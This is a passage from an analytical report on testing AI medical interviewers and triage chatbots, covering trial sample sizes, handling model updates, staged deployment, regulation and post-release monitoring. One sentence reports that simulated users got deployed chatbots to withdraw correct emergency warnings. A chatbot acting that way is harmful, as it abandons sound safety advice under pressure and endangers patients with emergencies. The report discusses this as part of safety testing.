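where *p* is the miss rate and δ is the margin. The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% and 80%. Without rounding them, the squared sum is 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² = 3,077 patients per group, or 6,154 in total.

If researchers randomise clinicians instead of individual patients, they need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and each additional one provides less new information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, and the required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. With 20 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, so each group needs 4,246 patients and about 212 clinicians. If researchers randomise whole clinics of 500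 patients each, *m* is 500. With the same correlation, the factor is almost 11, and each group needs about 34,000 patients at 68 clinics.

Having both the AI and a clinician interview every patient would make the result unreliable, because the first interview would let patients rehearse their answers for the second. This removes most of the advantage of needing a much smaller sample, which would be about 1,570 patients in total if the AI and the clinicians each missed 2% and half of those were the same patients.

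A margin of one percentage point would allow the AI to make up to 50% more serious misses than clinicians. Cutting the margin to half a point would quadruple the trial to about 12,300 patients per group. These sample sizes assume that the AI is exactly as good as clinicians. If it missed only 1.5%, about 1,200 patients per group would be enough to show that it was not a full point worse.

Few medical AI researchers seem to do such calculations. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of software that reads eye images, of which only 22% included one.

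### Adding more dangerous cases

Emergencies are rare, so even a large ordinary sample contains few of them. If one user in 1,000 has an emergency, an AI that misses half of all emergencies would still have a 22% chance of missing none in a study of 3,000 users.

Researchers can enrich the sample by deliberately recruiting more patients with dangerous conditions. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have such a condition and clinicians miss one in five of them, which gives the 2% used above. A one-point margin across all patients is then equivalent to a ten-point margin among the dangerous cases, from 20% missed to 30%. Testing that margin takes about 250 dangerous cases per group. An ordinary sample would need about 2,500 patients per group to include that many, while a sample where half the patients have a dangerous condition would need about 500. If only one user in 1,000 had a dangerous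 condition, an ordinary sample would need 250,000 per group, so enrichment is close to unavoidable for testing unsupervised use at home.

A ten-point margin would allow an AI to miss 30% of dangerous conditions when clinicians missed 20%, which few people would accept. A trial with a five-point margin would need about 1,000 dangerous cases per group.

Enriching a trial with dangerous cases makes false alarms a smaller share of hospital referrals than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose an AI sends 90% of people with a dangerous condition to hospital, along with 10% of everyone else. If half of the sample has a dangerous condition, 90% of the people it sends need to go. If only one user in 1,000 has one, fewer than 1% of the people it sends need to go, and the unnecessary referrals might overwhelm the hospital. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the results to match the ordinary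 mix of patients, but only if they also recruit enough ordinary patients to measure false alarms accurately.

The additional patients may also be unrepresentative. Haemorrhages are easiest to find in an emergency department, where the patients have already realised that something is wrong and a nurse has usually asked about the headache. Recruiting there would miss patients like the woman who took painkillers and went to bed, whom an AI adviser would need to catch. Recruiting through telephone advice lines and urgent GP appointments would help, but more slowly. Researchers also can't delay urgent treatment for an interview, so they would have to leave out the sickest patients or interview them while they waited for a scan. Clinicians in the comparison group will also be more alert than usual if they know that half of their patients are seriously ill.

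A less distorting method is to let a large, ordinary group of patients use the AI, then search their medical records to find those who had a dangerous condition. Experts would review every interview with these patients and a random sample of the rest. This reduces the number of interviews experts must review, but not the number of patients the trial must recruit.

### Models that change before the trial ends

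Developers can object that any large trial will describe a system nobody uses any more. Brodeur and colleagues began their study in April 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. By then, Palepu had announced a version of AMIE that conducts video consultations (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, 2026), and researchers were testing models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on the TeleMedBench benchmark. Tan and colleagues also published results from Gemini 2.5 Flash that month.

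Some of the delay comes from how researchers recruit patients and supervise the chats. The Boston study completed 100 interviews in about eight months, and at that rate a trial of 6,154 patients would take about 40 years. The PreA study enrolled 2,138 people in about three months by approaching them in waiting rooms, and at that rate could have enrolled 6,154 in about nine months. A trial can therefore finish before its model is obsolete if a physician doesn't have to watch every chat.

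Developers cannot assume that a newer model is a better interviewer. GPT-6 Luna was recent when TeleMedBench tested it, but it asked very little and diagnosed poorly. A new model may have more medical knowledge but write longer questions, end the interview sooner or reassure people more readily. Basu writes that PreA on a newer base model could behave differently, "for better or worse", and recommends treating any deployment as locked to the model and time of its trial.

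The simplest solution is to freeze the version, as the PreA researchers did before enrolment. The trial result then applies to exactly one system, which the developer can keep offering. However, patients do not benefit from improvements, and the developer depends on the model's supplier to keep the old version running. Freezing also requires researchers to report which version they tested. Only 27% of the 131 studies of eye-image software did so.

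A bridging study is smaller than the original trial and links a new version of the AI to the version tested in that trial. Researchers could run both versions on the same simulated patients and actors, then randomise a modest number of real patients between them. With 500 patients per version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 84% in how often the AI asks an essential question. For serious misses, they would have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to about 5.3%, but a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise. A bridging study can therefore detect changes in how the AI interviews, but researchers would need the earlier trial or other evidence to connect those changes to harm.

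Repeated bridging can also allow quality to decline. If each version may have a miss rate one percentage point higher than the last, five updates could raise the rate from 2% to 7% without any comparison failing. Trials should therefore compare each new version with the original standard, preferably using a current group of patients who see a clinician.

An adaptive platform trial allows for model updates. It runs continuously, adding and dropping versions under rules set in advance, and all versions share one comparison group. Researchers can stop testing a poor version early. They should compare each version only with patients who enrolled during the same period, since winter patients differ from summer ones. Recruiting enough patients for each version is difficult. A trial that recruited 700 patients a month, replaced its model every three months and split patients equally between the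 AI and clinicians would have about 1,050 patients per version, a third of the number the non-inferiority calculation requires. Pooling several versions would help, but only if they are similar enough for results from one to provide evidence about another. A chatbot with 100,000 users a month would provide enough patients, but researchers would still have to find out what happened to them.

Freezing the system suits the main trial, and bridging studies suit small updates such as a correction to the instructions. A new base model is closer to a new interviewer, and only a service large enough to run a platform trial could test each new model properly. Published experience offers limited guidance on these choices. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on monitoring and updating medical AI, describes the methods and terms in that research as too varied to make a single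 pooled estimate the priority.

### From simulated patients to unsupervised use

A developer could combine these designs in the following sequence. How many stages are needed depends on the product's intended use. For example, a product that only prepares histories for clinicians could stop after stage 3.

| Stage | Question | Approximate numbers | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated patients and actors | Does the AI have obvious faults? | 60 runs of each dangerous case; 100 to 300 interviews with actors | No missed emergency in a fresh set of runs after the last correction |
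| 2. Half-silent interviews in a clinic | Does it find out what real patients know? | 10 patients, a pause to review them, then 300 | No serious harm, and few important facts that emerge only when a clinician asks |
| 3. Histories for clinicians, compared with a form | Do clinicians miss no more with the AI's history? | 3,077 patients per group, or 4,246 if researchers randomise clinicians | Any increase in serious misses is below the margin, allowing for chance |
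| 4. Advice on urgency that a clinician checks before the patient acts | Does it recognise emergencies? | 1,000 dangerous cases per group and at least as many ordinary ones | Missed emergencies are within a five-point margin, and local services can cope with the false alarms |
| 5. Supervision withdrawn in steps | Does safety depend on the supervisor? | 3,000 patients at each step | No serious harm from the AI's advice |
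| 6. Limited unsupervised release, with access now or later at random | Do users fare at least as well as they would have otherwise? | 30,000 or more, with follow-up | Wider release only if harm stays below a limit set in advance |

Several parts of this sequence have precedents. Kwong and colleagues place a silent trial between development and clinical use. Brodeur and colleagues paused to review the data after interviewing ten patients. They also call for further studies without prior triage. Graham and colleagues describe reducing oversight in phases, and the PreA study showed that a large randomised trial is feasible. The order of the six stages, the numbers and the conditions for moving on are inferences from the calculations above. A health service might reasonably choose a stricter margin for headaches than for sore throats.

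In the first stage, 60 runs of a case without a miss exclude a failure rate above about 5% for that case. At least one of the simulators should have played no part in training the interviewer. The second stage takes place before any clinician sees the AI's output, so researchers can compare the AI's findings with the clinician's without the AI's output influencing the clinician. The AI would always interview patients first, so the clinician would benefit from patients having rehearsed their answers. This biases the comparison against the AI, which is safer than a bias in its favor.

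Stages 3 and 4 use different comparators because they concern different uses. In stage 4, researchers would randomly assign patients to two groups, recording the AI's advice for one and a triage clinician's advice for the other. A clinician would check the advice in both groups before any patient went home. Stage 5 is the first stage in which a patient could be harmed because no clinician had read the conversation in time, so it should start with patients who have an appointment within a day or two.

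A single serious harm in stage 5 need not end the programme. The researchers could correct the fault and restart the stage with 3,000 new patients. Or they could leave the system unchanged and continue to about 4,700 patients, which would still rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 if no further harm occurred. They would have to choose between these rules before the stage began, because a team that keeps adding patients until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass an unsafe system.

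## What regulators and reporting guidelines require

No regulator requires developers to follow a sequence like this one. Whether the maker of an AI interviewer needs clinical evidence depends first on the product's stated purpose. A medical device needs such evidence, though not necessarily from a trial, while a general assistant that gives the same advice may need none.

### How intended use decides

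Suppose the woman with the kettle describes her headache to a general assistant, and then to a clinic's intake system built on the same language model. Both ask how fast the pain came on, and both tell her to go to hospital. The clinic's system is a medical device in the United States, Britain and the European Union because its supplier sells it for judging how urgently patients need care. The assistant's maker sells it for general use, such as recipes and tax questions. OpenAI states that even ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are currently outside the jurisdiction of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American device regulator.

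The British regulator, the MHRA, does not accept the disclaimer "this is not a medical device" from a company that makes medical claims elsewhere in its labels or advertising. But a company that makes no such claims can offer a very capable medical adviser without counting as a device manufacturer.

An intake system can also avoid regulation by limiting what it does. If it only records what patients type and passes it on, it is probably an administrative tool, but adding a list of likely diagnoses can make it a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

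American law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes how the FDA has recently relaxed its oversight of such tools. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so the same software may need authorisation if it shows its list of diagnoses to patients but not if it shows the list only to doctors. This rule fits history-taking badly, because a doctor can check the AI's conclusions only against its summary, which lacks any answers the AI failed to obtain.

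### The United States

The FDA has no specific rules for generative AI devices. It held advisory committee meetings on these devices in November 2024 and on those for mental health in November 2025. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no expectations about evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

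The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information may end by telling the patient what to do. It would count sending everyone to hospital as a harm.

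Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks, which could cover follow-up questions and premature conclusions. They would then confirm the results clinically by one or more of five routes, two of which don't fit an AI interviewer well.

| Route | What it can show about an AI interviewer |
|---|---|
| Retrospective tests on real patients' inputs | How it reasons from answers to somebody else's questions |
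| Shadow deployment, with output hidden from care | Little about its questioning, unless it talks to patients |
| Consultations with patient actors | How it questions people who know which symptoms matter |
| Clinicians' judgements of real cases | Whether its questions and advice look sound to an expert |
| Prospective study | How it performs with patients, and what happens to them if the study follows them up |

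*The routes are from Innolitics' account of the FDA paper. The right-hand column applies the arguments of earlier sections.*

Under the FDA's proposal, a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case. If the agency decided that testing with actors playing patients was enough for some products, an AI interviewer could reach the market without having questioned a real patient. Innolitics reports that the FDA is also considering whether to compare devices with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA leaves sample sizes open, although sample size determines whether a study can detect rare harms.

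Existing law does not always require a study with patients either. Many devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are equivalent to one already on sale. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. By either account, the FDA has not cleared a language model to take an open-ended history and diagnose patients by itself.

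### Britain and the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. Software that advises on headaches may belong there because a missed haemorrhage can kill, though a developer could dispute the classification.

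Every device needs a clinical evaluation. The regulation defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, which excludes conversations with a language model playing a patient. However, it requires a new clinical investigation by default only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions. Manufacturers of other devices may rely on published studies of an equivalent product. They may also use non-clinical tests alone if they can justify why clinical data would be inappropriate, which would be hard for a product whose performance depends on how patients answer.

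The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that need an outside assessment, including risk management, human oversight and testing against measures set in advance. It does not require patients to take part in the testing. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed postponing them and applying them less directly to medical devices. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. General assistants are subject to lighter duties, such as making clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

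Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the British rules, much diagnostic software falls into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has long planned to move more of it into higher classes. It runs the AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to examine regulatory problems, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. As in the EU, manufacturers must evaluate clinical evidence but do not always have to run their own study.

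| | Must the maker run a study with patients? | Could simulated evidence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not always | Possibly for some products; the FDA has yet to decide how it would treat generative AI |
| European Union | Usually for class III, otherwise not always | Only if the maker justifies doing without clinical data |
| Great Britain | Usually for class III, otherwise not always | Only if the maker justifies doing without clinical data |

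*Requirements for an AI interviewer that counts as a medical device.*

### What reporting guidelines ask

Reporting guidelines are checklists that many journals expect researchers to follow. They make a study easier to judge, but they do not set a standard the AI must meet. Four are relevant to AI interviewers.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what researchers must report |
|---|---|---|
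| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in healthcare | Model, prompts, data and how the researchers set the correct answers |
| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | Chatbot version, how the researchers put questions to it and how they judged its answers |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of AI decision support in clinics | Users, setting, errors, safety and changes made to the system during the study |
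| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | Version, how the AI receives its inputs, how people use its output, and analysis of its errors |

None of the four reporting guidelines has an item for evidence that a patient simulator has been validated. Such an item would have little use in DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI, which were written for studies in real care. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART do apply to studies without patients, but a researcher can follow either one by describing the simulator fully, whether or not its scores predict anything.

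*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* follows TRIPOD-LLM and describes its methods in detail. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a message from the patient or a relative. The median message was 564 words long, and each had to contain every fact needed to judge urgency. Few frightened people would write such a long and complete message. The researchers regenerated the messages with another model as a check and call for further tests in which chatbots have to elicit the information. The report is transparent, but even complete reporting cannot show whether real users would get the same advice.

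DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI also leave researchers to decide the sample size, the comparator, what rate of missed emergencies is safe and the minimum length of follow-up. The PreA trial, for example, could report its shorter consultations perfectly without showing whether the diagnoses were right.

### Use already under way

People already ask chatbots for health advice without waiting for any of this. Sixteen percent of American adults do so every month, and OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. These figures measure use rather than benefit, and many of the questions are probably about diet or exercise rather than new symptoms.

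Licensed autonomous services are much rarer and narrower. The best-known are in Utah, where a state office can agree to suspend a rule for one company for a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that these agreements do not affect the FDA's powers and are not endorsements.

The first, with Doctronic, allows an AI to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a list of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. At first, a physician approves every renewal. The AI could originally have started working alone after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately, and the state must agree. Even if no patient were harmed in 250 renewals, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

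In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy had reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

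In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe for it. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history form, and the AI chooses from eight topical treatments. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, then hold weekly reviews of the next 400 after the AI has sent them. After that, they review at least 10% each month.

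Utah has kept the risks low by excluding emergencies, unstable patients and controlled drugs. Because of these restrictions, these services provide hardly any evidence about how well an AI interviewer can judge whether a new patient's headache is dangerous.

### Whether to require trials before release

Many doctors want evidence before these systems are used. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wants the Doctronic pilot halted. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe, effective and equitable. If it is reasonable to require such evidence for repeat prescriptions, it is more reasonable still for an AI that diagnoses new symptoms. Bean and colleagues want systems tested with users before release, because tests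 without users missed most of the failures.

People on this side also argue that release is hard to reverse. Once a health service has replaced its nurses' phone line with a chatbot, it no longer has an easy comparison group, and its patients may have nowhere else to call. A regulator's approval may also lead people to trust a chatbot more than they trust a general assistant, so it could do more harm at the same error rate.

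Others reply that delay also harms patients. Utah began its pilot partly because patients struggle to find or afford a clinician to renew their prescriptions. An interviewer that misses one emergency in five may still be far better than no care at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device and AI companies among others, warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

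Strict rules could make patients less safe if they apply only to medical devices. If a clinic has to wait three years for a trial of its intake system, its patients can meanwhile ask a general assistant that has had no such trial, has no link to the clinic and may have no instruction to ask when symptoms began. Some patient advocates would therefore regulate more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

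Innolitics argues for relying more on monitoring after release. A trial tests one version of a product in one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Innolitics would profit from this approach because it builds testing systems for such companies, but its argument about changing models is sound. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring. Lenz says the agency has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

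Both sides could accept some testing before release. Mittal and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind their simulator, recommend simulation as standard practice for triage chatbots. Their simulated users got chatbots already in use to withdraw correct emergency warnings, which revealed the fault without a trial or an injured patient. The two sides would find it harder to agree on who should bear the remaining risk. A trial exposes a few thousand people who have agreed to take part and whom researchers follow up, while an early release may expose millions who have not agreed, although many of them already take a similar risk.

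### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring works best for faults that appear in the conversation. Suppose an update makes an AI interviewer ask 70% of headache patients about onset instead of 90%. Reviewers who read 100 headache conversations from before the update and 100 from after it would very probably notice the drop. This could take them a day, whereas a trial would take months. A company can also track how many users give up, how often the AI recommends hospital, and whether either figure differs between languages.

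The FDA paper suggests repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. Repeating a benchmark can show that a new version does worse than the old one on the same simulated patients, but it will still miss any fault that the original test missed.

Missed emergencies are harder to find because the company has to learn what happened to patients after the conversation. Suppose a million people with headaches use a chatbot in a month and 1,000 of them have a haemorrhage. The chatbot sends 900 to hospital and tells 100 to stay at home. If 30% of those sent to hospital report back but only 3% of those told to stay at home do, the company hears about 270 successes and three failures. The chatbot then appears to miss about 1% of haemorrhages when it misses 10%. Some of the 97 missed patients who didn't report back may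 have died, and the others may not think to tell a chatbot what the hospital found.

Low response rates are normal. Even in the *SymptomAI* study, whose participants had agreed to take part in research, fewer than one in ten reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious injuries they learn about, but this duty does not cover injuries they never hear of. Makers of general assistants that are not medical devices do not have this duty.

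Contacting a random sample of users would remove some of this bias, but it would find few missed emergencies. If the chatbot told 900,000 of the million users to stay at home, the 100 with a haemorrhage would be one in 9,000 of that group. A survey of 1,000 of them would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, even if everybody replied. Searching hospital and death records for all 900,000 would find most of the 100, but the company would need to know who its users were and have permission to search their records.
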